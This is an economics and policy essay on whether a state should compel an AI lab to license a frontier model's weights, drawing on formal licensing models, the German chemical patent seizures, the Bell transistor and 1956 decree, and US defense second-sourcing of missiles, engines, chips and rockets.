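If M has a commercial life of six months, A would not train it, because it would lose money even as a monopolist. The licensing order saves buyers $0.78 a unit if M lasts nine months and $2.44 if it lasts three years. Compulsory licensing therefore lowers prices most in slow-moving markets, and A sells in a fast-moving one.

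A head start reduces the royalty A needs. If A sells M alone for the first six months, it earns $1.5 billion. It then needs another $500 million from the 600 million units that licensees sell in the second half of the year, which requires a royalty of $0.83 per unit. If A sells M alone for eight months, it recovers its whole cost.

Late decisions do more harm. Arbitrators could easily take a year to settle a royalty, and if licensees had to wait, M would be obsolete before B sold anything. If licensees could start at once and settle up later, B would have to guess the royalty when setting its price. Suppose B charges $1.50, expecting a royalty of $0.50, and sells 600 million units before the arbitrators choose $1.67. B then owes $700 million more than it planned. A cautious B would charge $2.67 from the start, and buyers would get no benefit if the royalty turned out to be low.

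A also has to guess the rate, because it must commit $2 billion to M's successor before it knows what the rate will be. If it thinks $0.50 and $1.67 are equally likely, it expects to collect $1.3 billion, so it does not train the successor.

The government will also be tempted to set the royalty too low. Once M exists, A has already spent the $2 billion, and licensees will serve M even if the royalty is zero. A government that thinks only about M would choose the lowest rate it could defend in court, and labs would expect the same treatment for their next models. They would doubt any promise of a higher royalty, just as the hospital doubts A's promises about prices. Congress could write the rate into law before A starts training, but it would then have to guess what the model will cost and how long it will sell.

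### When A competes with its own licensee

The example assumed that many licensees compete until none makes a profit. *Compulsory Licensing of Technology and the Essential Facilities Doctrine* (Aoki and Small, 2003) models one licensee and an owner that keeps selling the product. Each firm chooses how much to sell. The price is (a + 2c + r) / 3, where a is the lowest price at which nobody buys, c is the cost per unit and r is the royalty per unit.

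If each unit costs $1 to supply (c) and demand falls to zero at a price of $7 (a), A's best price as a monopolist is $4. Competition from B lowers the price to $3 if B pays no royalty. A royalty of $1.67 per unit raises it to $3.56 and leaves B with only about a quarter of the market. With a royalty of $3, the price returns to $4 and B sells nothing. A high royalty can therefore leave a second source with too few customers to justify keeping chips ready for an emergency.

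A also needs less from B than in the first example, because it still earns a margin on its own sales. A recovers its $2 billion with a royalty of about $0.68, and buyers pay about $3.23. Many licensees would have brought the price down to $2.67, so the price depends on the number of licensees as well as the royalty.

A one-time fee would serve buyers better than a royalty in this case. It does not change what B earns on an extra unit, so the price stays at $3, and a fee of about $670 million is enough for A to break even. Aoki and Small nevertheless prefer royalties, which can return up to the full monopoly profit, whereas a fixed fee can return at most eight-ninths of it. A fee would also leave B with the loss if a better model replaced M after three months.

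The threat of an order can cost A money even if the state never issues one. With the same numbers, A and B would each earn $1.33 billion as equal competitors. If an order required B to pay A a quarter of its profit, A would end up with $1.67 billion and B with $1 billion. The two can instead make a private deal that keeps the price at $4 and their combined profit at $3 billion. If they split the extra $333 million equally, A gets $1.83 billion and B $1.17 billion. Buyers gain nothing, and A no longer recovers its training cost. The threat would help buyers only if competition authorities also policed such deals.

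This model covers only competition through sales. A could also send B the file late, document it badly or tell hospitals that B's copy is less safe. Aoki and Small also warn that owners who fear compulsory licenses may rely on secrecy instead of patents. A's weights are already secret, so its next step would be to stop selling its best model and use it only in-house.

An order weakens the inventor's incentive less when it comes from a country that provides little of the inventor's income. Non-residents received 90 percent of the patents granted in Australia in 1999, against 45 percent in the United States, so Aoki and Small reason that Australia could license foreign inventions without discouraging much research. A French hospital could make the same case for an order against A. But if every country outside the United States issued such an order, A would lose a large part of its income.

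### The race to lead

A royalty on M also affects firms that hope to overtake A. *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) models an economy in which two firms in each industry compete to improve their technology step by step. A firm's profit depends on how many steps ahead it is, and each innovation raises productivity by 5 percent. Firms do the most research when they are level. A firm with a long lead does less research, since one more step adds little to its profit.

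In one version of the model, followers climb one step at a time unless they pay a fee set by policy for a license that lets them catch up with the leader at once. With nearly full protection and no such license, only 8 percent of industries have a close race. With the best single fee, 66 percent have a gap of one or two steps, and average markups fall. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off in which more companies can compete to lead, but each leader loses its place sooner. It adds that the 1956 order it studied, against the Bell telephone company, did not test the second effect, because Bell was not active in the new industries that used its patents.

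Acemoglu and Akcigit found that intellectual property protection should be stronger for firms that are further ahead, contrary to what some earlier economists suggested. In the main version of their model, the best policy gives a firm one step ahead very little protection and a firm three or more steps ahead complete protection, which raises yearly growth from 1.86 to 2.04 percent. The prospect of a secure lead encourages every firm that has not reached it yet to innovate. In this model, the worst time for a state to order a license is when one lab has pulled far ahead, which is also when the state would be most tempted to do so, because dependence is greatest then.

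Acemoglu and Akcigit's other results suggest that licensing does the most good when followers use it to improve on the leader's technology. Their 2009 draft, *State-Dependent Intellectual Property Rights Policy*, points out that a follower would never take a license just to sell the leader's product, because price competition would leave both firms with no profit. Followers instead license the technology to build something better, which raises growth in the model from 1.86 to 2.58 percent. In the online appendix to the published paper, policy can set several kinds of fee at once. The best policy makes a license that only lets a follower catch up too expensive to use, and charges a moderate fee to a follower that builds on the leader's work and overtakes it.

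If this carries over to AI, a right to modify M and build on it would do more for progress than a right to run M unchanged, though the right to run M would be more useful to a hospital that fears an outage. A royalty on models that B builds from M could continue after M is obsolete, and so come closer to Tandon's low, lasting royalty. But B could distill M into a new model, and A would find it hard to prove that the new model came from M.

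### Theft, accidents and the value of a backup

None of these models includes theft or accidents. Licensing a published patent to one more company reveals nothing new, so economists had no reason to count that risk. With model weights, the risk could outweigh the gains from licensing. At the break-even royalty of $1.67 in the first example, buyers get 200 million more units, each worth between $2.67 and $4 to them and costing $1 to serve. Society gains between $330 million and $600 million, and the rest of the buyers' savings comes out of A's profit. If the extra copies raised the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $500 million, which would cancel most or all of the gain.

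The models also leave out the main reason for wanting a second source of M, which is the risk that a supplier suddenly goes bankrupt or loses its permission to sell. They include only the benefits of lower prices, better quality and faster invention. A ministry might pay the full $4 to B just to have an alternative if A fails. To judge whether that is worth the money, it would need to know how often A is likely to fail and how quickly B could take over, and the models don't provide an estimate of either.

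## Patent licensing under pressure: German chemicals, the transistor and the Bell decree

Economists have closely studied three cases of patent licensing under pressure from the US government. The government forced the licensing of German chemical patents after the First World War and of all the Bell telephone system's patents in 1956, and Bell licensed its transistor patents in 1952 while the government was suing it. In each case some patents became easier to use while similar ones did not, so researchers could compare the two groups. They mostly measure the effects by counting patents, because patent records go back far enough and figures on new products or research spending rarely do.

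### German patents after the First World War

The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. In 1918 Congress let the government seize them. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) counts 4,706 seized German-owned patents, of which American firms licensed 1,246. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation offered the licenses to any American applicant on equal terms, at royalties below market rates. Most firms took their licenses in 1920 and 1921.

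German firms had received 70 percent of US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested whether the seized patents helped American inventors catch up. They compared narrow US patent office subclasses in which an American firm had licensed a seized patent with subclasses in which none had. Higher tariffs and better universities should have helped American chemists in both groups, so any extra rise in American invention in the licensed subclasses probably came from the licenses. Using nearly 130,000 inventions, they estimate that extra rise at 20 percent.

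The main reason for doubt is that firms chose which patents to license. If they picked fields that were about to boom anyway, the estimate includes growth that the licenses did not cause. Evidence in the working-paper version, Moser and Voena (2009), suggests that they mostly did the opposite. American inventors had produced 85 percent of the earlier patents in the subclasses where seized patents were on offer, but only 50 percent in those where firms took a license. Firms chose fields where Americans were weak and progress was likely to be slow. French inventors, who could not get licenses, did not patent more in the licensed subclasses, so these fields were not simply booming everywhere. The estimate does shrink to about 10 percent when Americans are compared with all other non-German inventors, but that group includes British chemists, whose government had a similar scheme.

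The benefits came slowly. The largest rise in patent applications began in 1929, eight or nine years after most firms got their licenses. One reason was that the patents left out so much. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, gave detailed temperatures and pressures but avoided particulars about the catalyst, and American firms needed nearly a decade to copy the process. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's patents and production machinery but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it meant to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else could run the machines. Firms learned what was missing by making the products. Du Pont's own licenses raised its later patenting three to four times as much as other firms' licenses did.

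German inventors patented more after the war in fields where Americans had licensed patents, although drug companies often warn that compulsory licensing discourages invention. Baten and colleagues examined 79,591 chemical patents filed in Germany between 1900 and 1930. In the licensed fields, German inventors' patents rose from 10.8 a year per field before the end of the war to 16.5 afterwards, compared with a rise from 5.1 to 5.5 in other fields. The licensed fields therefore gained about 5.2 patents a year more than the others. Some of that could reflect new demand or scientific advances, so Baten and colleagues used foreign inventors' patents in each field to adjust for both. This cut the gain to about 3 patents a year, or 28 percent of the earlier level. The journal version, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, has the same figure.

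Some of the extra patents were probably worth little. Germany charged a renewal fee that rose every year, so owners kept only the patents they thought worth the fee. Among patents that owners renewed for at least five years, the gain was 17 percent. German firms may have filed some of the rest mainly to defend against rivals.

Selection is a problem here too, because American firms may have licensed patents in fields where demand was growing in both countries. Baten and colleagues respond that the licenses clustered in war-related fields such as dyes and explosives, where German producers had too much capacity after 1918. In azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German patenting fell. They also repeated the estimate using fields where the US government had seized patents, since it seized all of them regardless of demand, and found a larger gain of about 38 percent. I don't think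 this settles the matter, because Germans had taken out American patents in fields where they hoped to sell abroad, and those fields might have grown faster after the war even without licensing.

They attribute the rise to competition. German patenting increased most in fields where firms had faced few rivals, which fits Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, in which firms do the most research when a rival is close.

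### AT&T licensed the transistor before the decree

The Bell System was the American telephone monopoly. Its holding company, AT&T, controlled local telephone companies, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research center Bell Labs, where physicists invented the transistor in 1947. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, like vacuum tubes, but are much smaller and more reliable. In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement approved by a court, which required AT&T to license Bell's patents. AT&T had already chosen to start licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952.

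According to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021), AT&T charged $25,000 in advance for a transistor license and credited the fee against later royalties. In April 1952, more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors work and how to make them, and over 30 companies then bought licenses. Bell's managers were reluctant to charge high prices during the antitrust lawsuit, which would have drawn attention to their market power. Some of its engineers also wanted outsiders to work on the device, because Bell would gain from better and cheaper transistors. AT&T offered all companies the same terms rather than making a private deal with one rival to keep prices high.

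Nagler and colleagues measured the effect by counting citations, which give a rough count of follow-on inventions because a new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They matched 72 transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical class that had been cited equally often before 1952. Citations to the two groups followed similar paths until the symposium. Afterwards the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135 percent of those the matched patents received.

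Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that few inventions resemble the transistor, so they also ran a check that needs no matched patents. They compared the citations that the transistor patents received from telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the market, with those from other fields. Only citations from other fields jumped. They could not tell whether licensing led to inventions that would otherwise never have existed or only sped up ones that would have come anyway.

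AT&T first charged a royalty of 5 percent of a transistor's net price. It cut the rate to 2 percent in 1953, and the decree reduced it to zero. Citations did not rise again at that point, so Nagler and colleagues conclude that access mattered more than the rate. But a fall from 2 percent to zero is small. In the earlier example with many licensees, lab A needed a royalty of $1.67 out of a price of $2.67, or 63 percent, to recover the cost of training its model M. The transistor case provides no evidence about a royalty that large.

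Of these cases, the symposia come closest to an order that a patent holder teach its licensees. Firms that sent staff to one increased their citations by about six times the level of the matched patents, while other firms increased theirs by about the same amount as that level. The firms that attended were probably also the most interested in transistors, so the teaching may explain only part of this gap. They were also few, and firms that had neither attended nor bought one of the first licenses accounted for about 60 percent of the total rise. Many of these other firms could have learned from the books Bell published on the symposia, which engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook".

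Former employees also spread know-how. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal from Bell and went on to make pocket radios. But inventors with no link to Bell account for nearly all of the measured rise, so written manuals may be the better thing for a state to demand if it cannot easily check whether A teaches well. Bell wanted its licensees to succeed, though, and A would have little reason to write a good manual for B.

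### The 1956 decree

Under the decree, Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. These made up 1.3 percent of all US patents in force. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but could not refuse an applicant. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

The government had originally wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The Defense Department lobbied against this because it relied on Bell Labs, which had developed radar during the war. According to Watzinger and colleagues, the department helped AT&T get the lawsuit frozen in 1952, during the Korean War. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later wrote that separating the companies would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The armed forces insisted on second sources for chips in later decades, but here they protected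 a single supplier because they depended on it. A government that runs its own work on M might protect A for the same reason.

AT&T itself proposed compulsory licensing in 1954 as a way to settle. Its shares had risen about 11 percent relative to other large companies early that year, as talks with the attorney general progressed. Investors apparently expected a settlement that would cost the company little.

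Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation after the decree, but only outside telecommunications. They again compared Bell's patents with closely matched ones from other companies. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the published study, reports that the two groups were cited at similar rates until 1956. Bell's patents were then cited more for about four years, until roughly when they expired.

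The 2017 draft by Watzinger and colleagues puts the increase in citations at 17 percent, or one extra citation a year for every 50 patents. The American Economic Association values the resulting inventions at up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree.

After the decree, citations of Bell's patents rose by 32 percent among young, small companies and individual inventors, and by about 6 percent among everyone else. Before 1956 Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent, with lower rates for companies that could offer patents of their own in return, but most newcomers had few to offer. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had rights to Bell's patents under an older agreement, and the decree excluded them from the free licenses. Their citations of Bell's patents did not increase, which makes it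 more likely that the decree caused the rise elsewhere.

About 42 percent of the patents mainly concerned telephone equipment, the market at issue in the government's lawsuit. The draft found no increase in follow-on invention there. Any company could now use Bell's designs, but Bell's local telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" as an antitrust remedy.

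The government sued again in 1974, and a 1984 settlement separated Bell from its local telephone companies, which could then buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). The paper estimates that telecommunications patenting rose by 19 percent compared with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, though its number of top inventions did not fall. The 19 percent is not strictly comparable with the 17 percent estimated for the decree, because the breakup came almost thirty years later and the earlier estimate is for citations rather than new patents. Still, patenting in this market grew once competitors could reach the customers, which free patents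 alone had not achieved.

### From patents to model weights

Bell's patents were public before 1956, so the 17 percent measures only the effect of removing the fee and the risk of a lawsuit. M's weights are secret, so an order to share them could lead to more new inventions. But A already sells access to M, whereas a patent owner can stop others from using an invention at all. A start-up can already build a hospital tool on M as a paying customer. The gain from an order would come from work that needs the weights themselves, such as modifying M in ways A does not offer or running it inside a hospital's own network. The patent studies don't measure how much of that work people would do.

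The long delay in American chemistry should not apply to running M. The file contains the finished model, whereas BASF's patents described a process and left out a key step, so B needs months of engineering rather than a decade of experiments. But if B wants to train a successor to M, it is much like Winthrop, which had the machines but no one who knew how to use them.

None of the owners in these cases lost as much as A would. The German firms lost control of their American patents but kept their German patents, their factories and their chemists, and were soon patenting in the United States again. They had also made their inventions before anyone knew that the United States would seize the patents. But if a state announced that it would license every future frontier model, A could take this into account before paying for the next one.

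Bell lost some royalties but kept its telephone monopoly. Regulators limited the return it could earn on its investments, so telephone customers largely paid for its research. Watzinger and colleagues think this is why Bell had little reason to cut back. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, and Bell's total patenting stayed only slightly below what they would have expected without the decree. However, Bell built less on its own earlier patents and shifted its research toward telephones, the only business it could still enter. A has no regulated income to fall back on, and M may be most of what it sells, so Bell's record is weak evidence that A would keep inventing.

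The decree made Bell's patents free only if the patent office had published them before January 24, 1956. From early 1955, when Bell already knew roughly what was coming, its patents took longer than other companies' to reach publication. Watzinger and colleagues suspect that Bell was delaying them on purpose to reduce its losses. Similarly, if an order covered only the models that A had released by a certain date, A could hold back a finished model until the date had passed. It could also release a small improvement to M under a new name and argue that B had no right to it.

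In one respect, a weights order has better prospects than the Bell decree had in telephones. Bell owned the companies that bought its equipment, while hospitals and ministries are independent of A and can switch to B. But many of them will use M inside other products, such as software for patient records. If A owns that software, or has an exclusive contract with its maker, it can make the software work only with A's copy of M. B would then have the model but few customers, much like a company that made telephones to Bell's designs after 1956. The state would have to require A to let its products work with any licensed copy, and that rule would probably matter as much as the license.

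The choice of licensees also depends on what the state wants. Small newcomers made the best use of Bell's patents, so a state that hopes for new inventions should include them. If it wants to keep the hospital supplied during an outage, it needs large hosts, because few small companies have enough spare chips to take over A's customers. The Bell evidence doesn't show how well large hosts would do.

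None of these studies measured whether customers could keep buying a product when its maker stopped delivering. Patent citations count new inventions, but a hospital that loses access to M needs the same model back within days. The closest of these cases to an outage is the shortage of indigo, the blue dye used in navy uniforms. In 1914 Germany supplied 90 percent of American demand. Britain's naval blockade then cut off the supply, and the last shipment of German dyes arrived in March 1915. Moser and Voena report that the price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound to nearly 70 cents in 1917.

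Compulsory licensing came too late to help. Congress did not let American firms use German patents until two and a half years after the last shipment, and most licenses followed three years after that. Du Pont got know-how earlier, through a November 1916 deal with the British company Levinstein, which had bought a German indigo plant that Britain had confiscated. Even so, Du Pont struggled for years, and some of its early batches of blue dye came out green. With M, B would learn much faster than Du Pont did, so more of the delay would come from issuing the order and getting hold of the file. To prevent a gap in supply, the state would have to do both before A failed.

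## The record of second sources in defense buying

Armed forces often pay for a second maker while the first is still delivering, whereas the United States looked for its own indigo makers only after the German supply had stopped. The US military has mostly brought in second makers as a customer, without compulsory licenses, by moving part of its orders to another company. The first maker cooperates because it wants to keep the remaining orders.

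### What a government can do as a customer

Federal agencies must normally let every capable company bid for a contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Establishing or maintaining alternative sources* lets an agency exclude one supplier to establish or maintain another. The head of the agency must find that this serves one of six purposes, which include lowering overall costs, having a supplier ready for a national emergency, ensuring "the continuous availability of a reliable source", and meeting a critical need for medical or safety supplies. Each contract needs its own signed finding, and a finding based on cost must estimate the savings. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that wins every tank contract. The Pentagon could exclude it from one competition so that other tank makers get some work.

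*Subpart 206.2* of DFARS, the Pentagon's purchasing rules, lets an agency exclude a supplier partially as well as totally. The agency can therefore split each year's order between two makers, usually giving the larger share to the cheaper one. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the general Federal Acquisition Regulation, keeps the power to exclude almost unchanged. The government's 2026 order to buy AI from several vendors also works through purchasing. A veterans' hospital could use these rules to bring in another lab's model, but the rules would not get M to B.

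The leader-follower contract, in which the original maker teaches a second one, comes closer to that. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.4* calls it "an extraordinary acquisition technique". An agency may use it only if no other source can meet its needs without the leader's help, and the leader may give only the help the follower needs to produce the item. The agency can hire the leader and have it subcontract part of the production to the follower, hire both companies and pay the leader for teaching, or hire the follower and have it pay the leader for its help. The contract must settle what happens to the leader's trade secrets. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 17—Special Contracting Methods* (2025) cuts these rules to one paragraph but keeps the technique.

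Under such a contract, an agency could pay A to teach B to run M. The limit on help would probably exclude teaching B to train M's successor. A would also have to agree, and a lab that earns most of its money from private customers can refuse more easily than a missile maker can.

Few agencies used second sources even during the Cold War. *Cost Effectiveness Of Dual Sourcing For Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 55 high-value military items from 1981 and found that two or more makers were producing 27 of them at once. Those 27 accounted for about 5 percent of the spending reviewed. Lower prices were not the military's main reason for using a second source for any of them. It mostly wanted enough factories for a war. Of six civilian agencies, only NASA reported any such purchases. Three agencies, including NASA, said their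 orders were too small, and the others said they bought commercial products that many companies sold. M is also a commercial product, but only one company sells it, so the others' reason does not apply to it.

### How two missile makers came to teach each other

The best-documented case is the Tomahawk cruise missile. *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a RAND study by Birkler and Large, describes how the Navy-led project office set up second sources for the missile, its engine and its navigation unit. The technology owner's bargaining power differed from one negotiation to the next.

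General Dynamics built the missile's airframe and McDonnell Douglas built its guidance system. The project office wanted one company to guarantee the whole missile, but General Dynamics would not guarantee a guidance system it had not made. The office therefore asked each company to teach the other to build its part, so that both could build complete missiles. Talks began in August 1981 and went slowly. Neither company held exclusive rights to the important parts of its product, so the office could in theory give both designs to a third company. Once the office raised that possibility, the two companies agreed to the exchange.

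The office guaranteed each company 30 percent of every year's order and let them compete on price for the other 40 percent. If the teaching stayed on schedule, each company's guarantee would rise to 40 percent in the first two years. In a year with 400 missiles, that would raise the guarantee from 120 missiles to 160 and leave 80 to compete for, instead of 160. Falling behind would also reduce each company's payments for work in progress. Even so, neither company was ready to compete for the 1984 order, and competition began a year later.

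The Navy refused to fund the arrangement. The companies paid for their own tools and for the exchange of technology, and recovered the money gradually through the price of the missiles. The project office expected them to spend their own money more carefully than the government's. Starting up the second producer cost less than 2 percent of the projected cost of making more than 4,000 missiles.

Williams International, the small company that made the engine, had never manufactured at a high rate, and the project office worried that it would fall behind. Williams did not want to license a competitor, but the office and the Air Force threatened to develop a different engine. Williams eventually agreed to choose a second maker, with the office's approval, and prepare it for production. In return, Williams received a 12 percent fee on each engine the second maker built.

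The office had less success with Litton, which had developed the navigation unit. Litton would license the unit, but it would license the critical gyroscope and accelerometer parts only to another Litton division. The office considered an alternative design, decided it would cost too much over its lifetime, and accepted Litton's Canadian subsidiary as the second source. That protected the Navy against a fire or strike at one Litton plant, but it would have helped much less if Litton as a whole had gone bankrupt or refused to sell.

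Lab A is in Litton's position because only it has the weights of M. If a government offered A a contract for a second source, A could propose one of its subsidiaries, or a cloud company that runs M under A's control. The government could refuse, but its threat to go elsewhere would be believable only if another lab had a comparable model. In the 1970s, the Pentagon could also pay to develop a new engine because few other customers wanted one, whereas a government that paid for a new frontier model would be competing with labs that sell theirs worldwide.

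The exchange between the missile makers was also more equal than the one between A and B would be. Each had something the other needed, and each received a guaranteed share of a larger product. B would have little to offer A unless B were another frontier lab. Two frontier labs could agree to run each other's models in an emergency, which would give both a reason to write good instructions.

Competition lowered the missile's price, but prices barely moved in the first two years. Birkler and Large give an average price of $1.04 million per missile in 1985 and $0.56 million in 1989, in 1985 dollars. In 1987 McDonnell Douglas bid about 15 percent less than General Dynamics and won 60 percent of the order. General Dynamics then cut its price sharply and won 70 percent in 1988, and McDonnell Douglas took back the larger share in 1989. Serious competition began five years after the Pentagon approved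 the plan, while model M may be obsolete within two years.

### Two engines for the same fighter

The Air Force bought two competing engine designs for its F-15 and F-16 fighters. Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine could stall when pilots changed the throttle quickly, and the company and the Air Force disagreed about who should pay to fix it. The Air Force helped General Electric develop a rival engine, and in 1984 it split a year's order, taking 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney.

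Pratt & Whitney nearly lost the whole order. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025) reports that the company's price rose steeply if the Air Force bought anything less than all the engines, and that the Air Force gave it a share anyway to keep the competition alive. A could similarly offer a ministry a large discount only if the ministry sent all its work to A. A rule that requires a second source would have to limit such discounts, or following it would cost the ministry a lot.

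The shares moved back toward Pratt & Whitney, which won 55 percent of the 1988 order. The old F100 had stalled up to once per thousand flight hours, while the improved version stalled at most once in 20,000. General Electric's engine hardly stalled at all. The Air Force estimated that the competition would save up to $3 billion over 20 years. Some of the F100's improvement might have come without the competition, since Pratt & Whitney was already working on the engine. The Air Force had to keep separate spare parts for each engine, but a serious fault in one design would ground only part of the fleet.

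Congress wanted to do the same for the F-35, a newer fighter with a Pratt & Whitney engine, and paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop an alternative. The Pentagon repeatedly tried to cancel the second engine, but Congress kept restoring the money. The 2009 law reforming weapons purchases named dual-sourcing as one way to preserve competition, according to *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, from the Washington think tank CSBA. Congress gave up on the engine in 2011. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* reports that many officials attributed the decision to short-term budget pressure, though others welcomed a single supplier.

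A review by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that competition would have to cut purchase and running costs by about 18 percent to repay the investment, and the institute did not expect savings that large. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics* reports that this and two other reviews nevertheless agreed on several benefits, including better readiness, more responsive contractors and a stronger industrial base. None of these benefits lowered the savings needed to break even. A ministry that pays B to keep M available would have the same trouble defending the expense, because it would pay every year and patients would not notice the outages it prevented.

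Budget cuts ended many other second sources after the Cold War. By 2020, 98 percent of the lower-tier suppliers in the American munitions industry were the only source of what they made, or the only one the buyer used. When Ukraine began using up shells and missiles in 2022, the United States struggled to raise production. A law that requires a second source for M should therefore specify who pays for it when the buyer has little need for it.

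### Chips and rockets

The American military spread second-sourcing through the early chip industry by requiring suppliers to find a second domestic company that could make an interchangeable chip. The companies had to share technical details and production knowledge. Makers of commercial products adopted the practice too. Intel licensed AMD in 1976, and in 1982 the two signed a ten-year agreement to exchange technology, largely because IBM wanted a second supplier for the processor in its personal computer. The military influenced the 1982 agreement indirectly, by helping to make second sources a normal condition of sale.

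Intel stopped sharing its designs when it no longer needed to. It introduced its 386 processor in 1985 without sharing the design with AMD, and computer makers bought the chip anyway. AMD developed a compatible version and began selling it in 1991. An arbitrator ruled in AMD's favor in 1992, and California's highest court upheld the award in 1994, when Intel was already selling the Pentium, two generations later. A lab could likewise share M willingly with its licensee while customers hesitate to depend on one company, then withhold the successor once they have built their software around M. B would also have a harder time than AMD, which could buy a 386 and study it. If B can only query M, it can distill M but cannot recover the weights.

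Since 2003, Congress has required the president to provide resources and policy guidance to sustain at least two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, that can carry any national security payload. Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V met this requirement. In 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses in United Launch Alliance, which left the government with two rockets from one seller. The Atlas V also used a Russian engine, which became a serious problem after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

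The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 in 2015, which gave it a second launch company. When United Launch Alliance's new Vulcan rocket fell behind schedule, the Space Force moved a GPS satellite from the Vulcan to a Falcon 9, which launched it in December 2024. United Launch Alliance received a later satellite in exchange. The second source covered the first one's delay, as buyers hope it will, though the two rockets shared no design. The swap was possible because the military had long required rockets to connect to satellites in standard ways. A hospital could ask its software suppliers for similar standard connections, so that another lab's model can replace M without a rewrite. It would still have to check that the other model gives safe answers.

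### Why nobody knows how much second sources saved

The early studies found large savings. *A Review of the Literature* (Washington, 1997) lists average price reductions of 37 percent in a 1974 study and 35 percent in a 1979 study, and a median reduction of about 39 percent in a third. Most of the items were small electronic parts or subassemblies. Savings on major systems in the third study were only 10 to 18 percent. These studies mostly left out the cost of setting up the second maker and running the competition.

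The studies' estimates differ even for the same missile. Washington compares six of the studies, and the table below shows the lowest and highest estimates for each missile.

| Missile | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TOW | 9 percent saved | 48 percent saved |
| Bullpup | 14 percent saved | 46 percent saved |
| Sidewinder 9B | 6 percent lost | 17 percent saved |
| Shillelagh | 8 percent lost | 9 percent saved |
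| Sparrow 7F | 25 percent lost | 14 percent saved |
| Sidewinder 9D/G | 71 percent lost | 1 percent saved |

A Virginia Tech thesis, *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), examined prices in four missile programs and found that second sourcing had lost the government money in all of them. It attributes much of the price difference between competing makers to how many missiles each produced, since a plant that makes fewer spreads its fixed costs over fewer units. In 1984, GAO had found cost-benefit analyses for only one of the 27 items, so it could not tell whether the government had gained or lost. It did find that the less experienced maker offered the lower price for half of the items.

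The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what a single maker would have charged. Analysts estimate it with a learning curve, which assumes that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. On a 90 percent curve, each doubling cuts the cost to 90 percent of what it was. If the first missile cost $10 million, the 1,024th, after ten doublings, would cost $3.5 million on a 90 percent curve and $2 million on an 85 percent curve. If two competing makers charge $2.5 million for that missile, competition has saved 28 percent compared with a single maker on the 90 percent curve, but has raised the price by 27 percent compared with one on the 85 percent curve.

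The Tomahawk estimates vary for this reason. In 1987 the project office calculated savings of $1.2 billion through 1993, with the second source paying for itself after 130 missiles. A year later General Dynamics used ostensibly the same data and calculated savings of $433 million, with break-even after 1,400 missiles. Changing the slope of the project office's curve by one percentage point would have cut its estimate by about $500 million. Birkler and Large think competition clearly saved money and broke even at around 1,400 missiles, but they call the amount saved "indeterminate". A Navy cost center expected savings of $630 million by 1994, or $270 million after adjusting for inflation and for the costs coming years before most of the savings.

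General Dynamics had forecast that its costs would fall slowly if it remained the only maker, so competition could easily look good by comparison. Other missiles with one maker did better. Boeing was the only producer of a comparable air-launched missile, and by the 1,600th unit its cost had fallen to 15 percent of the first unit's, compared with 23 percent for the Tomahawk. But Boeing had won that work in a contest with General Dynamics, and it used competing suppliers for some parts. An initial contest may provide some of the benefits of a later second source, but it is unclear from Boeing's record what the company would have charged if it had never had a rival.

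General Dynamics also argued that the Navy could have saved another $189 million by accepting its 1985 offer to build all the missiles for several years. The project office accepted the arithmetic but replied that General Dynamics had made the offer while it was competing, and that nobody could count on further price cuts after the competition ended.

RAND's *Determining When Competition Is a Reasonable Strategy for the Production Phase* (2009) calculates how much competition would have to cut costs to repay the expense of a second maker. The buyer can compare this break-even figure, such as the 18 percent for the F-35 engine, with what past competitions achieved, instead of having to predict the savings. The method still depends on a forecast of the single maker's price, but the buyer can easily see how changing the forecast changes the result.

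A ministry could use this method for M. Suppose it spends $50 million a year on M, and that testing and approving B's service would cost $3 million, plus $2 million a year to reserve chips. If M stays in use for one year, competition would have to cut the ministry's bill by 10 percent to repay the $5 million. Over three years, the second source would cost $9 million against a $150 million bill, so a 6 percent cut would be enough. The ministry might also decide that a backup is worth $5 million even if the price does not fall.

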